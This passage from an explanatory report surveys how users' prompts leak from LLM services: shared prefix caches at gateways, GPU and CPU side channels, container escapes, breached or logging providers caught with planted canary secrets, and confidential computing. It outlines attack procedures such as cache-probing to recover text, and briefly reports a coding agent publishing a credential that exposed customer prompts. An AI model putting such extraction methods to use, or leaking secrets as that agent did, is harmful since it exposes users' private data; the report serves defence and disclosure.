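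In *CacheProbe*, Fahey (2026) tested whether customers of OpenRouter, a large gateway, shared a cache in late 2025. Two accounts that sent requests directly to Groq, Fireworks or OpenAI never shared one. When the same requests went through OpenRouter, Groq reported cached tokens for the second account every time and OpenAI did so in 4.8% of cases. Fireworks gave no counts, but its average time to first token fell from 428 to 386 milliseconds. The sharing stopped when each customer gave OpenRouter their own provider key. Fahey reported the problem to OpenRouter in November 2025. The company acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but didn't reply after he sent an invitation.

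Customers were still sharing a cache the following summer. Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested for this with four requests in *KeyPooling*. Customer A sends a long random text, customer B sends the same text, A repeats it, and B sends something unrelated. If the cached-token counts are 0, 1,408, 1,408 and 0, B has read A's cache. The third request shows that the cache is working, and the fourth shows that it doesn't report hits for everything.

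On OpenRouter, 12 of 28 popular closed models gave this result on at least one route. Those 12 accounted for about a third of the tokens sent to the 28 models. One model gave a clear negative result, 11 were inconclusive, and four were not tested. The researchers used one pair of accounts, so they can't say how often two random customers share a cache.

None of the five open-source gateway programs examined gave each customer a separate provider account by default. When customers shared an account, all five programs leaked information between them, whether the provider was OpenAI or Anthropic. Three programs chose a provider key anew for each request, so adding keys could spread one customer's text across more caches.

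A gateway with thousands of customers has to let some of them share a cache, even if it buys more accounts. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let its customers create additional organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organisation, and allows 100 workspaces per organisation.

Gateways could instead give each customer a secret label and attach it to all of that customer's requests, if providers promised to keep caches with different labels separate. vLLM has such a feature. When Sun and colleagues put a label in an OpenAI field meant for directing requests to servers, cache sharing between two customers fell from three out of three trials to none. But OpenAI doesn't offer the field as a security barrier, and Fahey points out that requests with different labels could still reach the same server.

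Sun and colleagues also recovered unknown text through a commercial gateway, although under conditions that favoured the attacker. They stored a sequence of eight words, each from a list of four that the attacker knew, giving 4⁸ = 65,536 possibilities. The gateway reported cached tokens precisely enough to show each additional match. Because their own guesses could enter the cache, the researchers also sent the same guesses after an opening that the victim had never used, and compared the counts. They identified all eight words by testing 32 candidates, which took 258 requests including the checks. With 2,048 candidates for each word, the same procedure would need 98,370 requests. They found no commercial service on which they could reliably extract arbitrary text.

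### Noise, expiry and unpredictable words

In *CacheSolidarity*, Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) measured the timing difference between cache hits and misses on several models. They found that it grows with the model's size and the length of the shared text, and shrinks on faster GPUs. As a server gets busier, time spent waiting in the queue outweighs the time the cache saves, until hits and misses look the same.

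Rounding affects cached-token counts, but noise doesn't. Some routes report the counts in steps of 128, which hides most single-token matches. Sun and colleagues tested 192 positions in sequences of dictionary words. An attacker could identify the right word at all of them with exact counts, but at only 16 or 17 with counts in steps of eight.

Large services also spread requests over many machines with separate caches. Gu and colleagues had to send the victim's text 25 times to detect cache sharing in OpenAI's embedding model, presumably because a single copy rarely reached the machine that handled the attacker's request.

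Cache entries also expire. Pennas and colleagues list lifetimes of 5 to 60 minutes at OpenAI and 5 minutes on Amazon Bedrock, while Google lets customers keep some entries for up to 30 days. At Song and colleagues' rate of 111 requests per token, an attacker sending one request a second would recover fewer than three tokens in five minutes. But expiry does little to protect the system prompt of a popular application, because each new conversation puts it back in the cache.

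Providers typically cache only prompts above a minimum length, often 1,024 tokens, but this rarely stops an attacker who targets coding agents. Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode begin their requests with instructions that anyone can obtain, so the attacker starts with a long correct prefix. Sun and colleagues found 1,559 to 8,794 tokens of such text before the user's private request.

The attacker still needs a list of guesses that contains the truth. A random password has too many possibilities at every step, whereas a diagnosis or a manager's first name may be on a short list. Pennas and colleagues masked the private details in four collections of prompts and had a small language model guess them. The model guessed correctly for 23% to 53% of the prompts with such details, but on the first try for only 1.5% to 5%. An attacker would learn from a leaky cache which of the later guesses was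 right.

### What it costs to keep customers apart

Giving each customer a separate cache stops one customer from reading another's cached text. Gu and colleagues expected this to cost little, because different users seldom send the same long text. With agents, however, thousands of customers now send the same long instructions. Sun and colleagues replayed 3,000 chat conversations, each preceded by such instructions, and found that fully separate caches multiplied the cost by 2.29 to 3.14.

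That estimate is probably too high for long-running agents. The replayed conversations averaged about two requests each, which gave customers little chance to reuse their own caches. The cost model uses the same cache prices as OpenAI, 1.25 units to write and 0.1 to read. For two requests, the instructions cost 1.25 + 0.1 = 1.35 units with a private cache, compared with 0.2 if they are already in a shared one. For 30 requests, they cost 4.15 units with a private cache and 3.0 with a shared one, so the private cache costs 38% more.

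Selective sharing avoids most of this cost. Sun and colleagues propose that gateways share only instructions they have confirmed are public, and isolate customers from one another starting at the first private token.

Other systems decide automatically what to share. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) introduced SafeKV, which uses fixed rules and then a language model to find private information, and isolates what it finds. CacheSolidarity, built by Pennas and colleagues and called PrefixWall in an earlier version, ignores the meaning of the text and records who first sent each block. It lets a second customer reuse a block but marks the point where the shared text ends. From then on, other customers can't reuse the first sender's text beyond that point, so an attacker who tries one name after another gets a cache miss even when the guess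 is right.

| Defence | Tested by | What can still leak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate cache per customer | Sun and colleagues | No cached text from other customers | 2.29 to 3.14 times the cost of full sharing |
| Sharing only public instructions | Sun and colleagues | No private text, if the labels are right | 1.7% to 2.5% more than full sharing |
| SafeKV | Pennas and colleagues | Private details in about 3% of prompts | Slower, especially if the detector shares the model's GPU |
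| CacheSolidarity | Pennas and colleagues | Private details in about 4% of prompts | Speed within 5% to 10% of full sharing |

The first two rows come from a cost model and the last two from experiments. The code for SafeKV, a rival system, isn't public, so Pennas and colleagues tested their own reconstruction of it. The reconstruction missed indirect clues such as "I pick up insulin weekly", and its language model took around two seconds to check a prompt. It came close to CacheSolidarity's speed when the checks ran on a separate GPU.

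CacheSolidarity's 4% applies to attackers who have to guess private details. Someone who already has the law firm's contract can learn with one request that it is in the cache, because CacheSolidarity allows the first reuse. Pennas and colleagues acknowledge this gap and recommend full separation where customers need complete protection. CacheSolidarity can also switch itself off when the server is too busy for timing to reveal anything, which would be unsafe at a provider that reports cached-token counts.

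A provider could also delay its responses to cached requests so that they take as long as uncached ones. The provider would still save GPU time, as Gu and colleagues note, but customers would lose the faster response. It would have to stop reporting cached tokens and charging less for them, since either would reveal a cache hit.

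## What does a shared processor give away?

An attacker whose program shares a processor with another program can learn about it even without access to its files. The attacker can read data the other program left in memory, infer what it is doing from delays in their own program, or break through the software that separates the two. Researchers have recovered text from language models in all three ways. Most of these attacks require running code on the victim's machine, which someone who only sends prompts to ChatGPT or Claude can't do.

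### Memory left uncleared

A GPU contains many compute units, each with a small, fast store called local memory for numbers it is about to reuse. Programs for the GPU are called kernels, and running a language model takes a long series of them, at least one for each layer. On some GPUs, a new kernel could read whatever the previous one had left in local memory, even if the two belonged to different users.

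In *LeftoverLocals* (2024), the security company Trail of Bits tested 11 devices from seven manufacturers. One program filled local memory with a known value and another looked for it. The second program found it on GPUs from AMD, Apple and Qualcomm, and Google saw the same problem on some Imagination GPUs. NVIDIA, whose GPUs run most AI services, confirmed that its devices weren't affected.

The AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, a desktop graphics card, has 84 compute units with 64 kilobytes of local memory each, so about 5.5 megabytes can leak at a time. With a model of 7 billion parameters and about 33 layers, the leaks added up to roughly 181 megabytes per query.

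Much of the leaked data was fragments of the model's weights, which let the attacker identify the model if it was public. The attacker could then download a copy and wait for the running model to reach its last layer, which multiplies a short list of numbers by a large matrix of weights to score the possible next tokens. The list was only about 4 kilobytes, so it fitted in local memory and the attacker could copy all of it. Multiplying it by the downloaded weights revealed the next token. The reconstructed answers had some repeated, missing or wrong tokens, but were easy to follow. To keep the demonstration simple, the researchers had replaced one routine in llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, with a more conventional version.

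Apple fixed the problem in its A17 and M3 chips, but an M2 MacBook Air still leaked in January 2024. Qualcomm and Imagination released fixes for some devices. In May 2024, according to AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks*, AMD began rolling out a new operating mode that stops programs from running on the GPU in parallel and clears leftover data between them. Administrators have to switch it on, and AMD warns that it slows down machines that would otherwise run several programs at once. The affected products include the MI300X, a data-centre chip used for AI.

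### Watching which memory a model uses

Even if memory is cleared, one program can detect another's activity. Programs on the same GPU usually share a cache, which holds recently used data, and a table of recently used memory addresses. Both are small, so when one program (the victim) uses a piece of memory, it can push out an entry that belongs to another (the spy). The spy's next access is then slower, which reveals roughly which memory the victim used, but not what was there.

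In ordinary attention, the model reads the stored keys and values of every earlier token, so the pattern of reads reveals little about the text. Sparse attention saves time on long prompts by reading only the tokens that seem most relevant, perhaps a tenth of them. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) showed in *SPARLEAK* that this selection reveals the text. When they changed only the illness in a medical query, from obesity to asthma, the model read different parts of the same system prompt.

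The SparLeak attack monitors the blocks of GPU memory that hold the system prompt's keys and values. While the model reads a query, the spy estimates how often the model uses each block. While the model writes the answer, the spy records which blocks it uses for each new token. Each block holds many tokens, so the attack estimates which of them the model selected. A trained classifier then infers facts about the query or the next token of the answer.

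The researchers tested SparLeak on an NVIDIA L20, a data-centre GPU, with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three kinds of sparse attention. The queries were medical, financial and legal. On average, the attack inferred facts about the query with 90.9% accuracy and recovered 87.3% of the tokens in the answers. Its accuracy in identifying a patient's blood type from eight possibilities ranged from 55% to almost 100%, depending on the model and the kind of sparse attention.

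These tests favoured the attacker. The classifier chose each token from a list prepared for that kind of task, which is easier than choosing from the model's whole vocabulary, and the researchers generated the medical queries from templates. Outside the laboratory, the attacker would need to know the system prompt, and the prompt's keys and values would have to stay in the same place in memory. A busy provider also processes many customers' requests in one batch, which should make it harder to isolate one customer's pattern.

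A victim would probably not notice the spy, because it slowed the model by less than 8%. Chen and colleagues tried to disrupt the pattern by replacing some of the selected tokens with random ones. Replacing 30% of them lowered the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 90% to 73%, but it also made the model's answers much worse. Their score for overlap with reference answers fell from 0.48 to 0.16.

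Models made up of many small expert networks have a similar weakness, because the text determines which experts the model uses. On an NVIDIA A6000, the attack in *MoEcho* (2025) used delays in looking up memory addresses to recover most of the sequence of experts.

### When the wall itself fails

Cloud companies often run customers' programs in containers, packages that have their own files but share the machine's operating system. The NVIDIA Container Toolkit connects containers to the GPU through a helper program that has full control of the machine. *NVIDIAScape*, published by the cloud security company Wiz in July 2025, describes a flaw in this helper (CVE-2025-23266). The helper accepted settings from the customer's container, and one of these could make it run the customer's code. A three-line configuration file was enough to take over the machine and gain access to the data and models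 of every other customer on it.

Wiz had reported the flaw to NVIDIA in May, and NVIDIA published a fix two days before Wiz described the attack. The US cybersecurity agency CISA listed no known exploitation in an assessment included in the vulnerability database GCVE (2025), but it made that assessment only a day after Wiz's publication. The Hacker News (2025) reported Wiz's estimate that the flaw affected 37% of cloud environments. Many of those presumably ran only their owner's containers, so the share in which one customer could have stolen another's data was probably lower.

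Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and had also used container escapes to reach customer data at the cloud services Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz advises companies that use containers to add a stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine, which has its own operating system.

The software that serves the model can also mix up customers' data. Shi and colleagues used a known flaw in an old version of vLLM to replace the function that looks up each request's KV cache entries. Two test users then introduced themselves to the model as Alice and Bob, and both received a reply that began "Hello, Alice!"

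In *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, Ibrahim, Ikram and Salama (2026) found a flaw in llama.cpp that let one user of a server restore another user's saved conversation. The attack worked in all 200 trials and required only an account on the server. In July 2026, the researchers counted 1,221 llama.cpp servers that anyone could reach over the internet, though many may have had only one user.

### The processor that turns tokens into text

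Even when the model runs on a GPU, an ordinary processor usually converts its output tokens into text by looking each one up in a table. In *Detokenization Leaks*, Weiss, Konstantinov and colleagues (2026) reconstructed answers from the traces these look-ups leave in the processor's cache.

Each core of a typical Intel processor has a small cache with 64 sections. A token's position in the table determines which section its look-up disturbs. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, or about 2,000 per section, so a single look-up reveals very little. A classifier trained to identify individual tokens was right less than 1% of the time. But only some sequences of tokens make sense as English, so the researchers trained a language model to turn sequences of traces into text, much as Weiss had done with token lengths in 2024.

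Another language model judged whether each reconstruction had the same meaning as the original. For complete answers from general chats, the success rate was 57% to 87%, depending on the model, computer and software. The judge was lenient, however, accepting a sentence about "Cyanobacteria and fungi" as a match for one about fibromyalgia and chronic fatigue syndrome.

The attack did worse in harder tests, which covered only the first 32 tokens of each answer. On a live installation of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, it succeeded 30% of the time, compared with 62% under controlled conditions. On a newer Intel processor, it succeeded 38% of the time with one model and 32% with another.

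The attacker's program has to run on the same core as the software that converts the tokens. It also has to query the model to learn which traces go with which tokens, and 250 specially designed queries, taking about six minutes, were enough. A malicious plug-in on someone's own computer could do both. Many processors let two programs share a core at the same time. Switching this feature off would block the attack, but Weiss and colleagues cite a performance loss of 25% to 35%.

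On Apple's M-series chips, the CPU and GPU share a cache. *SLAC* (2026) describes how a program on the CPU, without access to the GPU, can use this cache to monitor the GPU as it looks up the numbers that represent each token. The program can then tell which of 128 or 256 groups a token belongs to, in both the prompt and the answer.

### Power, heat and radio signals

A chip's power use and temperature depend on the calculations it performs, so they can reveal something about the model it is running. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) used a GPU's power and temperature to infer details of publicly available models, such as their layers and attention heads (the parallel attention calculations within a layer). They needed only an ordinary user's permissions and no physical access to the machine. Knowing the design helped them create misleading inputs that fooled the models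 more than 93% of the time on average.

Recovering the weights takes much more effort. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, describes an attack called BarraCUDA on an NVIDIA Jetson Nano, a small computer for devices such as robots. The researchers placed a probe next to the GPU core and recorded the chip's electromagnetic emissions about 15 million times over 10 days. For each weight, they predicted the signal that each possible value would produce and kept the value whose prediction best matched the recordings. They also had to know the network's design and choose its inputs.

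*Kraken* (2026) describes a similar attack on tensor cores, the parts of a GPU that do most of a language model's arithmetic. Each weight affects many calculations, so combining their signals reduces the number of recordings needed. The researchers also looked for signs of a language model's weights and design in emissions measured farther from the chip, but this work was exploratory. For now, extracting weights this way mainly threatens devices that an attacker can get hold of, rather than guarded data centres.

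### Who gets close enough?

The table shows where the attacker has to be for each attack, and who might plausibly be there.

| Attack | Required position | Who might be there |
|---|---|---|
| LeftoverLocals | Own program on the same GPU | Another user of a shared server, or an app on the same computer |
| SparLeak | Own program on the same undivided GPU | A customer renting time on a shared GPU |
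| NVIDIA container escape | Own container on the same machine | A customer of a service that runs customers' containers |
| llama.cpp flaw | An account on the same server | A colleague, or another customer of a small provider |
| Detokenization Leaks | Own program on the same processor core | A plug-in or app on the victim's computer |
| BarraCUDA | A probe next to the chip | Someone who has the device |

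There seem to be no public figures on how often large cloud companies run different customers' programs on the same GPU. In 2024, Trail of Bits thought that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft were unlikely to do so, but it had no conclusive evidence because cloud providers disclose little about how their systems work. Some customers rent a whole GPU machine, and others may get a physically separate part of a GPU. Wiz's warning concerned managed services where customers run their own containers on shared GPU machines.

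Dividing a GPU may not fully separate its users. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature gives each part of a GPU its own memory and share of the cache. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) cites two 2026 attacks on GPU isolation, one of which, *Behind Bars*, targets this division of the cache.

A chat service can put thousands of customers' requests on one GPU without exposing them to SparLeak, as long as only the provider's own software runs there. Customers send only text, so they can't run kernels that measure the GPU's memory accesses directly. They can still time the answers to find out what is in a shared prefix cache.

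### Keeping data apart

Giving every customer a separate machine would prevent most of these attacks, but it would lose the savings from batching and leave many GPUs idle. A provider can keep most of those savings by running only its own serving software on its GPUs and continuing to batch customers' requests. This keeps an attacker's spy program off the GPU, but it doesn't help if a flaw in the serving software exposes one customer's data to another.

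Clearing memory prevents leaks only if no other program can read the data first. Trail of Bits found that one driver for AMD GPUs cleared local memory with a separate kernel, so an attacker's kernel could run before it and read the data. Ibrahim and colleagues also recovered prompts from a computer's ordinary memory after the model had finished answering, because the software had made several copies of them. Clearing the memory removed many of these copies, but not all.

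Shi and colleagues designed GIFT to prevent mix-ups like the one between Alice and Bob. The serving software handles only encrypted prompts and answers, with a different key for each user. A small, separate program called the monitor holds the keys and is the only software that can operate the GPU. It records which user owns each region of GPU memory. Whenever the serving software requests a kernel, the monitor checks whose data the kernel would combine and blocks it if the data belong to different users. The monitor encrypts each answer with its owner's key before passing it to the serving software.

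An earlier method of tracking data on GPUs followed every instruction and made programs 2.5 to 5.7 times slower. GIFT avoids most of that work because a user's data usually occupy continuous stretches of memory and the kernels are known in advance. Suppose a kernel adds a list of numbers to each row of a table with *B* rows and *H* columns, where each row belongs to one user. Tracking every instruction takes 7 × *B* × *H* steps, while GIFT needs 2 × *B* + 1. With 100 rows and 5,000 columns, that is 3.5 million steps compared with 201. The monitor does these checks on the CPU while the GPU runs earlier kernels.

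On a server with eight NVIDIA A800 GPUs, GIFT reduced the request rate the system could handle at the same response speed by up to 5%, and its maximum throughput by up to 4.1%. GIFT has rules for 29 families of kernels, and developers have to help write the rules for new ones. A second version, GIFT-CC, uses confidential computing to protect the data from the machine's operator as well. It reduced throughput by up to 10.7% when the model used speculative decoding, but most of that reduction came from the confidential computing hardware. Compared with a system that already used this hardware, GIFT-CC reduced throughput by at most 2.4%.

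## What happens to prompts inside the companies that run the models?

In 2023, a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI found that it might also have exposed to others the names, email addresses and partial card details of 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour window. Users noticed the bug because strangers' data appeared on their screens, but customers see nothing unusual when an intruder or an employee copies prompts inside a company. In 2026, security researchers detected some of this copying from outside by planting secrets in their own prompts and waiting for someone to use them.

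### Secrets planted in prompts

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) describes the fullest measurement so far. Between July and November 2026, Moore's team at Dragos, an industrial security company, sent about two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and credentials, which security researchers call canary tokens. The credentials included passwords and keys to real but empty accounts on Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business.

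Suppose a prompt asks a model to tidy up a configuration file that contains one of these keys. Three weeks later, someone tries to log in with the key. The researchers look it up and find which prompt contained it, when and to which service they sent that prompt, and with what privacy settings. Nobody could have guessed the key, and no other prompt contained it, so whoever used it must have got it from that prompt or a copy of it.

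The links work similarly, because they lead to a server that the researchers watch. A visit to a link is weaker evidence of snooping than a login, because some programs open every link they come across, while there are few innocent reasons to log in to a stranger's cloud account.

A secret planted in a prompt shows which prompt was read, but not who read it or where on the path they got it. When a gateway, a provider and perhaps a reseller all handled the same request, the secret could have been taken at any of them. The researchers had to use the pattern of thefts to work out where.

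### Three breached providers

Dragos found attackers stealing data from at least three inference providers, which it hasn't named. The earliest breach began in mid-July, and none of the three companies knew until Dragos told them, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026).

In the largest breach, the attacker got every one of a couple of hundred AWS keys, each sent in a single request to one provider during a few short windows in late October. The provider had rejected some of these requests before any model ran, so the attacker was probably copying traffic where it first arrived, rather than reading it from the model's memory or from a log of answers.

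Within hours, the attacker was testing some of the keys. The attacker looked for stored files and more passwords, and tried to add new users to keep access to the accounts and to create keys for Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models. Criminals can resell such access. Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, cites incidents investigated by Google in which criminals ran up more than $100,000 in charges on a victim's account in one day. A prompt can therefore be worth stealing for a key pasted into it, even if the thief doesn't care about the conversation.

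In the other two breaches, some of the stolen requests had a zero data retention (ZDR) setting, under which the provider promises not to keep them after processing. Even a provider that keeps this promise has to hold each request in plain text while the model processes it, and an intruder can copy it then.

NEAR AI, a model provider, disclosed in its *Security Incident Report* (2026) that an intruder had exploited a flaw in SGLang, the model-serving program, to run code on one of its servers. On 8 November the intruder could have watched users' requests as the server processed them, including some sent in a mode designed to hide them from the operator. The company confirmed that the intruder had downloaded account details for about 100 users and chat histories from some older agents.

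### Sellers who log what they receive

Other prompts leaked without a break-in. On one inference marketplace, requests go to the reseller with the lowest price. Dragos found resellers who offered the lowest prices and logged the prompts customers sent them. A reseller who profits from the prompts can charge less for the answers, which in turn attracts more prompts.

These sellers appeared to be individuals on home internet connections. One of them, using a Mac in France, took passwords from two prompts and typed them by hand into the researchers' test servers. The same machine tested several of the planted AWS keys. Dragos hasn't named the marketplace or said it belongs to OpenRouter, the large gateway whose customers shared caches.

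### Forwarding that customers didn't know about

Dragos had sent one of the AWS keys tested in France through a different gateway, whose operator was forwarding some of its traffic to the marketplace without telling customers. The operator has since told Dragos that it stopped.

The researchers then traced about 2,000 routes and found several hundred systems that they couldn't identify. A machine rented from a cloud company may give no sign of who is using it, so these systems weren't necessarily spying on anyone. But customers can't judge the privacy policy of a company they can't identify. The researchers also found a seller that added about 1,000 hidden tokens to every prompt, so its customers couldn't be sure what the model had read.

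### Links opened despite privacy settings

Dragos's fourth finding concerns a Chinese AI lab, also unnamed. Between July and October, the lab's systems opened links from more than half of the planted prompts sent to its models. The share was about two-thirds for prompts marked "no data collection" or ZDR, so the settings made no visible difference. The same systems also opened links from prompts Dragos had sent to American companies hosting the lab's models, so using an American host hadn't kept those prompts, or at least the links in them, from reaching the lab.

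In another case, someone posted a planted link in Feishu, a Chinese workplace chat application, 24 days after Dragos had sent the prompt containing it. Within two minutes, three computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai had opened it. Dragos had disclosed only the first eight characters of the link, so whoever posted it had a stored copy. The people who opened it may have been staff investigating Dragos's complaint, but the link had still been kept for more than three weeks. Dragos concluded that someone was reading a stored copy of the whole prompt, but a log containing only links would explain this equally well.

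*Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), by the anoni.net community, describes an explanation published on 24 November by MiniMax, a Chinese developer of AI models. MiniMax says its security monitoring system extracted links from some forwarded requests, saved them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. Some of these requests were marked ZDR (zero data retention). MiniMax has deleted the saved links and switched the system off on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. It says that, apart from the opened links, it found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

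Dragos didn't name the lab, so it isn't certain that MiniMax is describing the same events. The explanation is plausible because security software often opens links to check whether they are dangerous. But saving links from a request marked ZDR is still retention, and some links are secrets because anyone who has them can open the documents they link to. Deleting the logs protects customers from a later theft, but it also destroys records that an investigator could have compared with Dragos's.

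Atlas Cloud, which resells MiniMax's models, was more cautious and told customers who had used three of those models on its platform to treat every secret they had sent as exposed.

Chinese law gives foreign customers little protection. Rules in force since August 2023 forbid generative AI providers from unlawfully keeping records that identify a user or unlawfully sharing users' records with others. The rules cover only services offered to the public in mainland China, so they seem to exclude a request that an American customer sends to an American host.

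### What the planted secrets can't measure

Dragos says the attackers "almost certainly" copied real customers' prompts too, because the providers processed them alongside the secrets it had planted (Constantin, 2026, *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers*). This is an inference, since the researchers could only follow their own secrets.

In the largest breach, the attacker caught all 200 planted keys, so it is reasonable to infer that real requests were stolen too. An attacker copying a random 98.5% of the traffic would have had only about a 5% chance (0.985²⁰⁰) of catching them all, so this attacker was probably copying nearly all requests like the planted ones. But every planted request contained a key. Software that searched the traffic for keys and saved only the requests containing them would also have caught all 200, and would have ignored requests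 without keys, such as a question about a blood test. The thefts therefore give strong reason to think that real requests containing credentials were stolen, but weaker reason to think the same of other requests.

The study can't show how common such breaches are either. Rašić (2026), in *OpenRouter and AI supply chain (in)security*, notes that OpenRouter alone advertises more than 80 providers. Dividing three by 80, which gives about 4%, would not produce a meaningful estimate, because Dragos tested widely used services rather than a random sample, and those services aren't necessarily on OpenRouter's list. Sending two million prompts doesn't make up for this, because ten thousand prompts to one provider still test only one provider.

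The count of three is also a minimum. Dragos can detect a theft only if someone uses the bait, so it misses a thief who keeps the keys for later, an employee who reads a prompt out of curiosity, and a company that saves it for training. Even if nobody touched a service's links and keys, someone may still have read its customers' prompts.

### What zero data retention means in practice

When a customer asks OpenRouter for zero data retention (ZDR), the gateway sends the request only to endpoints on its ZDR list, where an endpoint is one provider's entry point for one model. The setting, which Rašić calls "sort of a wish, not a hard rule", only controls where the request goes. It doesn't delete anything on the provider's machines, so the customer depends on the list being right and on every company further along the path keeping the promise.

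According to OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (22 November 2026), the company removed three providers from its platform and withdrew ZDR status from 125 endpoints. Some of these endpoints belonged to providers that Dragos had flagged, and OpenRouter included others as a precaution. It notified all potentially affected customers and said that the findings showed no breach of OpenRouter itself.

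By 1 December, OpenRouter hadn't named the three providers. They may not be the same three that Dragos found breached, since OpenRouter acted on its own investigations and Dragos had also reported companies for ignoring privacy settings. OpenRouter lists security announcements it has received, with links to notices from Novita, Phala and Together AI, but it doesn't say whether it removed any of those companies.

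OpenRouter is now adapting Dragos's method to keep testing providers, and checking network routes for undisclosed forwarding. An endpoint that lost its ZDR status must pass validation to regain it. Regular tests should catch a provider that opens links or lets thieves use keys. They can't confirm that a provider deletes everything, for the same reason Dragos's tests couldn't.

### Copies kept for other purposes

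Companies also store prompts to analyse how people use a product or to test their software. In 2026, two providers lost copies kept for these purposes.

Fireworks AI, which runs models for more than 10,000 customers, was breached twice. In the first breach, which it discovered on 6 October, criminals used the company's internal credentials to get into customers' accounts. They took account and billing information and, from a limited number of accounts, "secrets, datasets and incomplete models", according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026).

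The second breach began on 23 October at an outside cloud company that hosted some of Fireworks' research machines. A day later, the intruders moved from there to Fireworks' development machines, where they gained access to invoices, payment histories, datasets and other AI-related data. Fireworks hasn't given a total, but an unnamed source told Bloomberg that the breach covered tens of thousands of files, some containing customer data.

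Notion, a workspace software company that was a Fireworks customer, describes the breach in *Fireworks AI incident* (2026). On 2 November, Fireworks told Notion that intruders had accessed a small set of data, which turned out to be artificial test data. Notion disconnected its systems from Fireworks by the next morning and deleted everything it had there on 4 November. On 6 November, Fireworks said that the intruders might have accessed real customer data after all, and it confirmed the final dataset on 8 November.

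That dataset contained transcripts of chats with Notion's AI assistant from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Notion had been using Fireworks to sort conversations into categories for Insights, a feature that shows customers how they use the assistant. People whose chats were in the dataset may never have heard of Fireworks.

For the vast majority of affected workspaces, the transcripts weren't labelled with their author or workspace. This makes it harder to search for a particular person, but any names or passwords typed into the chat are still in the text. Notion told affected customers to treat the data as exposed and replace any credentials they had pasted in. Its own deletion on 4 November came too late to prevent the theft, because both breaches happened in October.

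The other provider, Together AI, notified customers in *Security event* (2026) that some prompts from June and July had leaked. According to Faisal's *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* (2026), the company had collected samples of customers' prompts for software testing and kept them in a private online repository. One of its AI coding agents then published a credential for that repository in the company's public code, and an outsider used it to download the samples, which included five credentials that security researchers had planted.

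Zero data retention, if every company had honoured it, would have prevented some of these leaks but not others.

| How someone got a copy | Where | Would zero retention have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder copied requests as they arrived | Largest breach found by Dragos | No |
| Seller logged customers' requests | Inference marketplace | Yes, if the promise bound the seller |
| Security system saved links | MiniMax | Yes |
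| Provider saved samples for testing | Together AI | Yes, for requests under the promise |
| Customer had transcripts analysed | Notion's data at Fireworks | Probably not, because Notion wanted the transcripts for its own feature |

### What customers can do

Dragos advises customers to choose the provider themselves, instead of letting a gateway pick one, and to avoid reseller marketplaces. They should also check that a privacy setting changes where their requests go. On OpenRouter, opting out of training excludes providers that train on customers' data but not those that only store it. Excluding providers that store data requires a separate setting, which is off by default.

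Sending requests directly to a large provider removes the companies in between. Dragos considers this the least exposed way to use an outside service, although its tests also recorded large American providers returning to open links after a request. One was still visiting a planted link more than two months after a single request to its search service. Search services normally fetch web pages, so this is less suspicious than a stolen key, but few customers would expect a provider to keep visiting a private link for that long.

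Leaving passwords, keys and private links out of prompts limits the damage if any company leaks the prompts. This has become harder with coding agents, which may send a file to the model before the user has looked at it. Customers can also plant canary tokens in their own prompts and treat any use of one as an incident.

Some governments assume that outside services may leak. Since 2023, Taiwan's Executive Yuan has barred its staff from giving confidential or personal information to generative AI, though they may use models on government premises after confirming that the environment is secure. Under Hong Kong's July 2026 guidance, officials should not enter classified or personal data into public AI platforms.

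Running an open model on one's own computer keeps prompts away from all these companies, though other programs and users on that computer may still be able to read them. The cheapest complete machine Dragos lists for this costs $6,950. Dragos thinks that for most teams, running models locally makes sense only for their most sensitive work.

### The Buckmaster dispute

A planted key reveals a theft because the thief has to use it on a system that its owner can watch. People can use an idea without touching any such system, as a dispute between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster illustrates.

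On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the famous Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics. Its AI agents had proved that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the subject but hadn't yet published. Live Science reported both sides' accounts that month in *Why would you ruin your career?*. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their work, which OpenAI denies having seen. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, and OpenAI says that those prompts could not have influenced its model.

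Buckmaster's accusation could be true even if nobody read a prompt, since people also hear about unpublished work in conversation. But text typed into a coding tool could in principle reach a research project in two ways, through an employee who reads the stored conversation or through training data. Buckmaster can't tell from outside whether either happened. Records of who opened the conversation and what went into training would help settle this, but OpenAI would hold any such records.

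A similarity between the two methods doesn't prove copying, because mathematicians often arrive at the same idea independently. OpenAI's denial may well be true, but the company can't prove it to Buckmaster without opening its records to someone both sides trust.

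## Can hardware keep the operator from reading the prompts?

Confidential computing lets a company run a model on a customer's prompt without being able to read the prompt. On well-configured machines, it slows the model by about 1% to 3%. It protects prompts well from administrators and from intruders who have taken over a server's operating system. It doesn't stop someone who can attach a device to the server's memory, and it can't make up for mistakes in the software that handles the prompt. In November 2026, an intruder was able to read requests at Phala, a provider that runs models only on confidential hardware.

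### From encrypted memory to a key

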